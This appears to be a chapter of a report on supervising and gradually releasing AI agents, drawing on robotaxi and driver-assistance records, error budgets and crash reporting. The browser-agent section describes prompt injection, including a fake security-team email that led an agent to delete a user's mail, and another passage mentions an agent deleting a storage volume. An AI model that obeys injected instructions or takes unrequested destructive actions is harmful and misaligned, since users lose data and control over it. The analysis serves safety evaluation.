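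People supervise an agent differently as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic attributes both changes to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving every step.

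This is plausible, but the reasons people gave Claude for interrupting it were mostly ordinary. They most often said they were supplying missing technical information or a correction (32 percent), or that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). An interruption also has to come in time to prevent the damage.

### Errors that look like finished work

Anthropic's testers saw clearly dangerous commands, but many of an agent's mistakes are harder to spot. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

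Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such errors, or 39 percent. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases. Better programmers caught more errors, but people who used agents more often did not. A company therefore can't rely on users' own judgment of whether they can supervise the agent, or assume that regular users have learned how.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026), professional developers described treating passed tests as a guarantee that code was correct. This saves a lot of reading, but it fails when the tests miss an error.

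A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and Dissanayake and colleagues found no overall difference in how often participants caught errors before and after a visible failure, so the effect needs a larger study. The share of errors caught also rose from 28 percent in the first half of the session to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen their earlier results. Both this feedback and practice may have contributed to the rise.

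### Where the comparison with cars fails

| | Driver assistance | Agent for mail and files |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The driver has seconds, and the car can't stop in traffic to ask a question | Damage can take less than a second, but the software can wait for days before acting |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo a crash | An undo can restore most files but can't recall a private message |
| Attention | The driver is in the car, and a camera can check where they are looking | The user may be at lunch, and can look at a request without understanding it |
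| Signs of an error | Most hazards are obvious to anyone who looks | The wrong file may look like the right one |
| Who suffers | Drivers, passengers and other people on the road, who may die | Users and third parties, mostly through lost money, data or privacy |

Most agent errors do much less harm than a car crash, which is a good reason to accept weaker supervision for an agent than for a car. In March 2023 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. A mail agent that deletes an invoice is unlikely to cause comparable harm.

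If the risk of dying doesn't keep every driver's eyes on the road, the risk of losing a folder is unlikely to keep users reading approval requests. The driver's job is also easier in one way, because a stopped truck is easy to recognize. To catch a bad deletion, a user may have to open two files with almost the same name and compare them.

The comparison with driver assistance fails most clearly on how long the user must pay attention. A driver has to watch the road for the whole trip because any second could matter, whereas an agent can do its harmless work alone and stop for approval before the few steps that matter. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions its models took for business customers and developers were irreversible. At that rate, if the invented agent does 20 tasks a week and takes 20 actions per task, about three of its 400 weekly actions are irreversible.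 A user who has to approve all 400 will soon click without reading, but might well read the requests if there were only three.

The share is probably higher for an agent that sends mail, since nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample were for software work. The software also has to recognize which actions are irreversible. But no carmaker can offer its drivers anything like this. Tesla has instead removed the supervisor from its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals and entered commercial use in September 2026 (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)).

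### Planting errors to test supervision

Crash records leave out the drivers who braked in time, so they can't show how often supervision works. Measuring that requires knowing how many errors there were to catch. Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and record whether the screener reports them. Before release, the maker of an agent can similarly insert known errors into the agent's work and record whether users catch them.

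For the invented agent, the test could go like this:

1. Recruit 200 people who resemble the expected users. Tell them that the trial includes safety tests, but not what kind.
2. Let them use the agent normally for four weeks.
3. In the fourth week, change one approval request for each person so that it proposes a destructive error, such as deleting a corrected invoice along with the duplicates. Make sure that nothing harmful happens if they approve it.
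4. Count how many refuse, and how many harmless requests they refuse as well.
5. Explain the test to everyone afterwards.

The planted error has to be rare and come late in the trial. In a laboratory experiment on visual search, people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. A trial with an error in every session would keep people far more alert than they will be at home. Waiting until the fourth week gives them time to get used to clicking "approve".

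If 60 of the 200 people refuse, the catch rate is 30 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 24 to 37 percent. Suppose the agent would otherwise make 1,000 destructive errors a week, with an average loss of $2,000 each, and approval is the only safeguard. The catch rate then determines how much users and third parties lose.

| Share caught | Where the figure comes from | Errors that get through | Weekly loss |
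|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | A hopeful guess | 100 | $200,000 |
| 39% | Hidden errors in code | 610 | $1.22 million |
| 30% | The invented trial | 700 | $1.4 million |
| 14% | Anthropic's testers | 860 | $1.72 million |
| 5% | The same, after 50 or more requests | 950 | $1.9 million |

The borrowed rates come from programming and may not apply to mail, so the company should run its own trial. The company also needs to count how many harmless requests people refuse, because a user who refuses every request will catch every error without getting anything done.

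Review time matters too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76 percent, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work but only 29.6 percent of the other's.

A second version of the test can measure what people notice afterward. The earlier calculation for the 30-day undo relied on a guess about how many wrong deletions and bad overwrites users would notice in time. With the participants' consent, the company could hide or alter one of each person's files, keep the original safe, and count how many people report the problem within 30 days.

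The same method can compare two designs, with one group approving every action and the other only the irreversible ones. If the true catch rates were 30 and 50 percent, a trial with about 93 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If neither group catches enough errors, the company shouldn't count approval as a safeguard, and will have to rely on the undo feature or take away the agent's power to delete.

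## Widening access in stages

A trial with 200 people can measure how often users catch an agent's errors, but it is too small to measure how often the agent makes rare ones. A company can learn that from real use by releasing the agent in stages, admitting more users or allowing more actions only after the agent has met conditions set in advance. The first users still bear the errors, but there are few of them, so the company can afford to compensate them for their losses.

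### Canaries and error budgets

Software companies release many ordinary updates this way. They send a small share of users' requests to the new version, called the canary, and the rest to the old one. If the canary fails noticeably more often, the company returns everyone to the old version. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty update fails on 20 percent of the requests it handles but receives only 5 percent of the traffic, so the service as a whole fails on 1 percent of requests.

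A rise that small is easy to miss in the overall figures, so Google recommends tracking the canary and the control separately. It also warns against comparing a new version with earlier results from the old version, because people may use a service differently on a Monday than at the weekend.

An error budget sets how much failure a team will tolerate before it stops releasing updates. If a service aims to handle 99.9 percent of requests correctly, its budget is the other 0.1 percent, or 1,000 errors per million requests. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a team that halts all changes except urgent and security fixes once its errors over the past four weeks exceed the budget. According to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, this removes a standing conflict between the people who write new features and those who keep the service running.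 A limit agreed in advance could also help a team resist releasing early when a rival has just released.

This kind of budget must not cover destructive errors. With a million users, the invented agent does 80 million tasks in four weeks, so a 99.9 percent target allows 80,000 failures. Its 4,000 destructive errors would use only 5 percent of that allowance. If an update made destructive errors ten times as common, they would cost users and third parties $80 million in four weeks and still use only half of the budget.

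The budget also recovers as old errors drop out of the four-week window, even though the deleted folders are still gone. Google notes that its canary calculation covers only whether the service is available and leaves out harm such as a data leak. A company can set a budget for nuisances, but for destructive errors it needs a stop condition, which is an event or failure rate, fixed in advance, at which it pauses or withdraws the release.

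Canaries can detect destructive errors only in a large release. With a million users, a 5 percent canary does a million tasks a week and should produce about 50 destructive errors. If the update doubles the rate, there will be about 100, an increase that is easy to detect. With 500 users, the doubled rate would produce only one error a week even if all of them had the update.

### Stages for the invented agent

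Suppose the company starts with 500 users, who give the agent 10,000 tasks a week. Six weeks without a destructive error would be 60,000 tasks, enough to show by the rule of three that the rate of such errors is below one in 20,000. If the real rate is exactly one in 20,000, the chance of seeing none in six weeks is about 5 percent.

So the hypothetical agent will almost certainly fail this stage. It will probably make about three destructive errors, costing users $6,000, which the company could easily repay in full. If a million people used the agent over the same six weeks, they would lose $12 million.

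If the stage is clean, the company can choose the next one by estimating how much harm remains possible. At one error per 20,000 tasks, 5,000 users would experience five errors a week, at a total cost of $10,000. Six clean weeks with 5,000 users would then justify another tenfold increase on the same terms.

| Stage | Users | Tasks per week | Most errors per week, given the last stage | What six clean weeks show |
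|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 10,000 | Unknown | Below 1 in 20,000 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 5 | Below 1 in 200,000 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 1 million | 5 | Below 1 in 2 million |
| 4 | 1 million | 20 million | 10 | |

In stage 1, the company should pause the release after the first destructive error, because the stage can then no longer show what it was meant to show. In stage 2, the company should stop admitting more people after one error, and suspend the agent's ability to delete and send after ten in a week. An agent that makes one error per 20,000 tasks would reach ten in only about 3 percent of weeks, while one with five times that error rate would reach ten in about three days. A class 4 failure, meaning serious injury or ruinous loss, should stop the release at any stage.

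The company must also limit how often it restarts the count. If it restarts after every error without fixing the cause, an agent with an error rate of one in 20,000 will eventually have six clean weeks by luck, on average after about 38 weeks.

This plan may be too strict. With the 30-day undo, the invented agent causes one permanent loss per 77,000 tasks. If the company counts only those losses, the agent has a 46 percent chance of passing stage 1 but almost no chance of passing stage 2, where it would cause about eight permanent losses. If the agent's work is worth $2 per user per week, a million users would gain $2 million a week and lose $720,000. A company that compensates people could reasonably set a looser limit for stage 2. With eight permanent losses in 600,000 tasks, it could still conclude that the rate is below one in 40,000.

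The company can also widen the agent's powers in stages. At first the agent could work on real mail but only list what it would delete, so nobody would lose a file in 60,000 tasks. Next it could delete mail with an option to undo, and only later send messages to new addresses. It is best not to add users and powers at the same time, because if errors then rise, the team won't know which change caused them.

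### Waymo's route to driverless cars

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has one of the best-documented staged releases. According to its early application to California, its cars drove 5 million miles on public roads before it introduced cars without a test driver in Phoenix. In the first million miles without a driver, the cars had two collisions of the kind that people would normally report to the police, which is the only kind Waymo (2023) counts when comparing its cars with human drivers.

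In a new city, Waymo first drives with a trained specialist in the car. It then removes the specialist and carries only employees, then members of the public from an interest list, and finally anyone with the app. In Houston, the interest-list stage lasted from February to August 2026 and served more than 100,000 riders, according to Waymo.

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe how their employer, Waymo, approves a release. They list twelve criteria, several of which have fairly close equivalents for an agent that handles mail and files.

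| Waymo checks | An agent's maker could check |
|---|---|
| Predicted crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers | Destructive errors per task, by severity class, compared with people doing the same work |
| Whether the car avoids crashes that other road users start | Whether the agent resists malicious emails |
| Improper stops and stranded cars | Jobs left half finished |
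| How often new kinds of dangerous situation turn up | How often new kinds of destructive error turn up |
| Whether monitoring finds new risks after release, and can lead to a suspension | The same |

According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies these criteria before important software updates as well as before expanding to new areas or vehicles. The people responsible for each method report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. Besides approving or rejecting a release, the board can cap the fleet's total mileage, divide the miles between cities, exclude conditions such as dense fog, and spread the update over several weeks.

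A company could cap the total number of tasks its agent does each week, much as a mileage cap limits driving. This would work well because it would limit the harm even if a few customers used the agent far more than expected.

Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, but Favarò and colleagues don't publish them. They argue that industry and regulators first have to agree on what to measure. The problem is industry-wide. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies' testing, found no generally effective way to decide when a self-driving system is safe enough. But without the targets, nobody outside Waymo can check whether a release met them.

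Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. By Waymo's own analysis, they were in 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been, and 82 percent fewer causing any injury. This is strong evidence that a company can release a dangerous technology gradually and do more good than harm. But the miles cover many versions of the software, so a good average doesn't rule out a new fault in the latest version.

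### Faults that got through

One such fault came from an update that changed how Waymo's cars predicted other vehicles' movements. The cars had long been designed to avoid blocking buses. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the update to August 20, 2025, its broad deployment to mid-September, and the first known incident to September 22. The earlier, smaller rollout therefore hadn't revealed the fault, possibly because few of those cars met a stopped school bus.

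On November 17, Waymo finished installing a fix to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. But Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said that its updates resolved the problem, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating other incidents from January 2026.

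Freeways have been harder for Waymo. It began taking public riders on them in November 2025, according to Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, and has since stopped using them three times.

| 2026 | What the cars did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| April | Drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, six times | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
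| May | Seven cars entered closed lanes near San Francisco in one day | Waymo restricted freeways again the next day, updated the software and resumed on June 25 |
| October and November | Entered closed lanes 11 more times | California barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo left freeways everywhere |

The first two rows come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the 11 later incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and that Waymo has recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles but does not yet have a permanent fix. California's order, which took effect on November 11, called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The order covered only California, but Waymo then withdrew from freeways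 in its other markets too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Waymo stopped quickly in May but probably resumed too soon. The failures came in clusters, including five in one day in April and seven in one day in May, so a few weeks without failures after a fix are weak evidence that it worked. A stop condition needs a matching restart condition, such as a set number of construction zones passed correctly.

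Waymo could at least stop the dangerous part of its service without shutting down the rest. It did the same when its cars had trouble with flooded roads. From April 20, it excluded places and weather with a high risk of flooding while it worked on a fix, according to NHTSA (2026). The maker of a mail agent could similarly switch off deletion and leave search running.

### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla has left itself fewer options by starting with Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. It began commercial service in Austin with a small number of them on September 3, 2026, and told NHTSA that it would add vehicles and places gradually. This resembles Waymo's approach. But gradual growth is a staged release only if Tesla has to meet set conditions before each increase, and there are none in NHTSA's notice.

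The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. The agency is asking what process and data Tesla relied on, and how far the certification depended on treating some standards as inapplicable. It has not found a violation. In October, NHTSA also began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless cars speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos as evidence and no crashes.

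If a Waymo update turns out badly, the company can put specialists back behind the wheel. Tesla can park its Cybercabs or restrict where they go, but it can't go back to having someone steer. An agent's maker would have the same problem if it removed the approval screen from the product instead of turning it off by default.

### Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic has published more failure figures for its Claude browser agent than most companies publish for any agent. The figures cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email to make the agent act against its user. In one test, an email claimed that the security team wanted messages deleted, and Claude deleted the user's mail without asking the user first.

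| Stage | Who could use it | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Research preview, August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | 23.6% without the new safeguards, 11.2% with them |
| Beta, November 2025 | All Max subscribers | About 1% |
| General availability, 2026 | All paid plans, though one version is still in beta | 0% to 0.3%, depending on the model |

These figures come from Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* and *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Each stage used a different test, so the figures are hard to compare, even though they seem to show steady progress. The first test had 123 cases. In the second, an automated attacker had 100 tries at each scenario. By 2026 the newest models resisted every attack in the original test, so Anthropic replaced it with harder attacks from professional testers.

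On the harder test, the best model and safeguards of November 2025 let through 16.7 percent of attacks, so the November product was much easier to hijack than the 1 percent figure indicated. Anthropic warned at the time that even 1 percent was a meaningful risk. Its current product lets through 0.3 percent or less on the same harder test, though the next set of attacks may be harder again.

The programmer Willison called the pilot's 11.2 percent attack success rate a "catastrophic failure rate". Whether it was acceptable depends on how many attacks users face. Suppose one task in 10,000 involves an attack and each user gives the agent 20 tasks a week. An attack would then succeed about once every four and a half weeks with 1,000 users, and 224 times a week with a million, or more, because a popular agent is a more attractive target. Anthropic had good reason to start small. It also blocked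 financial sites and told users to avoid legal and medical ones.

Anthropic said before the pilot that it wanted the failure rate "much closer to zero" before a wider release. It didn't say how close, so it is hard to judge whether the agent met a condition or Anthropic decided afterwards that the results were good enough. When Anthropic made the agent generally available, it also began letting Claude approve actions that Claude considers safe. The evidence for automatic checks is better than the evidence for manual approval, but Anthropic expanded access and autonomy at the same time, which will make any rise in errors harder to explain.

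### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is piloting an AI system from the start-up Doctronic that renews prescriptions. It covers 190 common drugs but not painkillers or injectables, and a human doctor must issue the first prescription, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The pilot has three phases, and in the first a clinician must authorize every request. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that the pilot was still in that phase after about three months. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the state wanted more time before drawing firm conclusions.

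The rule of three shows why a short record without errors proves little. A physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients of such a system, review prescriptions after they are issued until the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample.

| Patients without an error | Error rate that is still possible, at 95% confidence | The same, if the physician misses one error in five |
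|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 | 3.8% |
| 500 | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 | 0.75% |

These numbers would be far too small for drugs that can seriously harm a patient, because 500 cases would probably not reveal a rare, severe error. Limiting what the AI may prescribe, as Utah does, gives some protection regardless of the number of cases.

The weekly sample will also be slow to reveal errors. If the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and one in 200 is wrong, it will take about ten weeks on average to find the first error.

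Clinicians' corrections can supply evidence sooner. Doctronic gives the state an analysis, graded by risk, of cases where the AI and the clinicians disagreed. An agent's maker could do the same with every action a user refuses, and so learn from errors that did no harm.

### Why a clean stage can mislead

A stage without losses is good evidence about later users only if they resemble the early ones. Anthropic asked for testers who were comfortable with the agent and had no safety-critical setups, and such people may catch more errors than later users. If early users stop half of the invented agent's destructive errors and later users stop only a tenth, six weeks without a loss would show that early users suffer fewer than one loss per 20,000 tasks, but only that later users will suffer fewer than one per 11,000.

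Tasks also change, because people who trust an agent give it bigger jobs, as Summer Yue did when she moved from a test inbox to her real one. If only 600 of the 60,000 tasks involved a large inbox, the clean result shows only that the error rate for large inboxes is below one in 200. The company should therefore count exposure separately for each risky kind of task.

An update can make the earlier count nearly useless, as Waymo's school bus fault shows. A company can't repeat six weeks of testing for every small change, but it should for a new model. For smaller updates, it can release the change to a small share of users first (a canary release) and keep the old version ready.

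The delay before people notice an error may be the easiest problem to overlook. Suppose users take four weeks on average to notice a lost file. By the end of a six-week stage, they would have noticed only about half of the agent's errors. An agent with a true error rate of one in 20,000 would then have a 24 percent chance of finishing the stage with no errors noticed, compared with 5 percent if users noticed every error immediately. Waiting another eight weeks before deciding would cut the chance to about 6 percent. The company could keep the agent running during those weeks and only delay admitting more people. It could also avoid most of the wait by automatically comparing files before and after each task, for users who agree.

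### Agents that anyone can install

All of these stages require a company that can decide who gets the product and take it back. Waymo could pause its whole fleet because it owns every car. The volunteers behind an open-source agent such as OpenClaw lose that control once they publish the code, because anyone can then download it, change it and run it on their own computer. The volunteers can't limit the release to 500 users, may not know how many people use it, and can't force anyone to install a fix.

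Developers can still expand the agent's permissions in stages on each computer. A new installation could start by only reading and labeling mail, then gain the ability to move mail to a protected trash folder after 200 tasks, and to send mail later. Two hundred clean tasks only show an error rate below about one in 67, so this won't reveal rare faults, though it would reveal common ones caused by a user's setup, such as an inbox too large for the agent. Users could edit the code to skip the stages, but most would probably leave the defaults alone.

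The volunteers can also publish an experimental version and a stable one that is updated less often, with the stable version as the default download. New code would go first to people who had chosen the risk. The volunteers could ask users for permission to collect error counts. They could also have the agent check at startup for a notice that its version is dangerous and switch off deletion if it finds one.

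Companies that provide the model or the mailbox have more control. A mail service could let a newly connected agent delete only 50 messages a day and raise the limit after a month. The limit would slow down careful agents too, but it would work even if the user had removed all the agent's own safeguards.

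## Recording and reporting failures

A stop condition works only if the company learns about the failures that should trigger it. In stage 2 of the release, the company behind the invented agent suspends deletion and sending after ten destructive errors in a week. If the company hears about only one error in ten, the agent will have made about a hundred before the suspension.

### How failures drop out of the count

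Failures can stay hidden without anyone lying. Suppose the invented agent has a million users and makes its usual 1,000 destructive errors in a week. The shares in the table are also invented.

| What happens | Errors still in the count |
|---|---|
| The agent makes destructive errors | 1,000 |
| Users notice 80% of them | 800 |
| A quarter of those users contact the company | 200 |
| Support staff blame the agent for half, and the user for the rest | 100 |
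| 60% of these cost enough to meet the company's definition of an incident | 60 |
| Logs still exist for two-thirds of those | 40 |

The company would record one destructive error per 500,000 tasks when the true rate is one per 20,000. Each step that leads to this undercount looks reasonable to the person doing it. A support worker who refunds a user has dealt with the complaint, and an engineer without a log can't confirm the error.

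Some real failures have also been treated as something else. In April 2026, Railway handled one customer's lost volume as a support question, and the gap behind it was still open when PocketOS's agent deleted a volume later that month. TV4 blamed "the human factor" for its lost television season, which may be fair but keeps the case out of any count of agent failures.

Fixing a fault can also hide the failures it has already caused. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can quickly fix a fault for every user. It then has little reason to tell the people whose files the agent had already deleted, some of whom haven't noticed yet.

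### Crashes the carmaker never hears about

Carmakers can miss failures too, even though a crash is much harder to overlook than a missing file. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company, but usually only when the crash sets off an airbag, a seat belt tensioner or the mechanism that lifts the hood to protect pedestrians. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. The car also needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to send the data, so Tesla can miss severe crashes as well as minor ones.

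Tesla usually publishes its crash rates as miles driven per crash in which an airbag or other restraint deployed. Comparing these with a national rate for all police-reported crashes could make a Tesla look about five times safer than the average car even if it crashed just as often.

Companies can also have gaps in their own data. During the investigation into poor visibility, Tesla described limits in its data and labeling that kept it from consistently identifying crashes with Full Self-Driving on. NHTSA believes these limits could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

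Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving BlueCruise, its driver assistance system, from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of another fatal BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia, when federal investigators called a month later, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the collection to detect crashes.

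Tesla probably learns about more of its crashes than most rivals, which mainly wait for customers to file claims, and this makes its numbers look worse. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with good data recording may report more crashes because it knows about more of them. Similarly, a company that compared files before and after every agent task would report more errors than one that waited for complaints, even if its agent was better.

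### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company's first written reports to NHTSA left it out. In meetings with officials, employees relied on the full video to show the dragging and generally didn't mention it aloud, even though connection problems interrupted the video. A law firm that Cruise hired found no proof that employees had intended to deceive anyone, and blamed the failures on poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

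California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive resigned in November. The company later paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay another $500,000.

These penalties came to about $2.1 million, a trivial amount for a business on which General Motors had spent roughly $10 billion. Losing the permits hurt the business far more. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, but it cited cost and competition, so the omission was probably only part of the reason.

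NHTSA could punish the omission because Cruise had a legal duty to report the crash. A company that leaves an embarrassing detail about its mail agent out of a blog post has usually broken no such duty.

### The American crash-reporting order

That duty came from an order that NHTSA first issued in June 2021. Until then, the agency had learned of crashes involving automation haphazardly, from the news, the police or companies that chose to report them. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order's main rules, which would mostly apply to AI agents too. The last column is only a suggestion.

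| Rule for cars | What it achieves | Possible rule for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Only the companies that the order names must report, 106 of them in May 2026 | Car owners have no paperwork | Name the companies whose agents have the most users |
| The system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash | A crash still counts if the driver took over at the last moment | Count any loss of an item that the agent changed in the past 90 days |
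| A "crash" includes one that the car allegedly contributed to without touching anything | Companies have less room to judge what counts | Count unwanted actions even if the user approved them |
| "Notice" includes complaints, news reports and lawsuits, even if nobody has checked them | Companies can't wait for proof | Count support tickets and public posts |
| Serious crashes are due within five days, and lesser ones by the 15th of the next month | NHTSA hears while the evidence is fresh | Five days for class 4, monthly totals for the rest |

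A crash counts as serious if someone dies or goes to a hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, a crash is also serious if a vehicle has to be towed. Lesser crashes need a report only if they involve an automated driving system and damage property. Even then, if someone else hit the car, the crash usually needs no report unless the damage probably exceeds $1,000.

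NHTSA loosened the order, effective June 2025. It dropped the one-day deadline for the worst crashes, added the $1,000 threshold, and stopped requiring reports of driver assistance crashes whose only listed consequence was a tow. Companies with nothing to report no longer have to file a monthly form saying so. This saves work, but NHTSA can no longer tell whether a company that files nothing had no crashes or didn't look for any. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* that the new version dropped some reports and did little about under-reporting.

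In May 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to renew its authority to collect the crash reports for three years. The agency had received 14 comments, four of them from one person. Consumer Reports supported renewal but objected that companies can ask to black out the description of a crash. It also wants companies that can receive data from their cars to be required to check it for crashes. This would be the most useful change, because the present rule applies to whatever crashes a company learns of but doesn't require it to look for them. IIHS (2026), the insurers' research group, points out that no other national rule requires such reports.

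The main carmakers' association wanted a deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days, and one commenter wanted driver assistance removed from the order altogether. NHTSA refused both requests, and said the driver assistance reports had informed numerous investigations. It also rejected requests for independent checks because they would delay the first reports. It turned down requests for data on near misses and mileage because of the extra work.

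The order does seem to help find defects. Between June and December 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes with automated driving systems and 787 with driver assistance, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). By July 2026, the agency's follow-up with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. NHTSA is now drafting a rule that would make the order a permanent regulation.

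Reporting most agent errors individually would take too much work. NHTSA allows two hours per report and expects the whole car industry to spend about 19,000 hours a year on them. With a million users, the hypothetical agent makes 52,000 destructive errors a year, and reporting them at two hours each would take 104,000 hours. Its maker could write individual reports on the worst cases and have software produce monthly totals for the rest.

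### Why the counts can't rank companies

NHTSA calls the order an early-warning mechanism and says it isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) likewise argues that a raw crash count reflects both a system's behavior and the size of its fleet, because a system that drives more miles has more chances to crash.

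Suppose one company reports 40 destructive errors by its agent and another reports ten. If the first agent did two million tasks and the second did 100,000, the first made one error per 50,000 tasks and the second made one per 10,000, so the second agent's error rate is five times as high. Agent makers already count tasks, often because they charge for them, so adding the task count to a monthly report would take almost no work.

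Some questions can be answered without exposure data. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studies what kinds of crash automated vehicles have, using 2,450 incidents reported under the order. When two human drivers have a rear-end crash, one car strikes and the other is struck, so the ratio of striking to struck is 1. In the more severe rear-end crashes involving automated vehicles, the automated vehicle struck another only about once for every eight times it was struck. This is a good sign, though the ratio would also be low if automated vehicles often braked without warning and other drivers ran into them.

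Jang also found three ways to misread the data. Operators record driverless operation in different ways. A fleet may send a tow truck out of habit, not because of the damage. Differences in how many people were in the vehicles explain about 42 percent of an apparent gap in severity between automated and human-driven cars. A shared form for agents would also need to define mundane details, such as whether a file counts as deleted if the user restored it from the trash.

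### Near misses and the reports pilots send to NASA

Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses and, in late 2026, entered closed freeway lanes. They didn't hit anyone, so NHTSA's crash-reporting order didn't require reports of either failure. NHTSA learned of the alleged speeding by Tesla's robotaxis from a petition rather than a crash report. A regulator would most want to hear about failures like these, because it can still act before anyone is hurt.

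Aviation collects reports of near misses separately from reports of accidents. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly escaped the same accident at the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

In 1976 NASA started a system that lets pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report safety problems in confidence. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and it removes names before sharing a report. A pilot who broke a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended license. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and airlines still have to report accidents to the government.

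| | Crash-reporting order | Reports to NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Named companies | Individuals |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes | No |
| What it collects | Crashes | Mostly near misses and hazards |
| What happens to the reporter | The report can lead to an investigation or recall | NASA conceals the reporter's identity and the regulator usually waives the penalty |
| Can it give a failure rate? | Not without exposure data | No |

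A reporting system for AI agents could take reports from engineers, support staff and the people who manage a company's computers. They mostly fear retaliation from their employers and lawsuits, not losing a license, so the system would have to protect them from those risks. It should not protect a company that already knew about a serious fault and kept the product running.

Software companies can also record many near misses without asking anyone, because every refused approval, blocked command or restored file may be one. In the earlier example, the 30-day undo reduced 740 of the 1,000 weekly errors to nuisances. A company that counted only permanent losses would miss nearly three-quarters of its evidence about what the agent does wrong.

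### 487 agent incidents

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe what is probably the largest incident collection devoted to agents. They searched 17 kinds of source, including news reports, security advisories and court records, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records up to September 5, 2026.

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
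|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Security flaw that someone reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

People rarely publish stories about near misses, such as an agent almost deleting a folder, so the 87 of 92 records with real harm in the second row don't show that 95 percent of an agent's failures do harm. Only 38 of the 92 records concern a generative AI system that itself took the action, and 34 of those 38 involve real harm. Most of the other 54 records involve physical machines that don't use generative AI.

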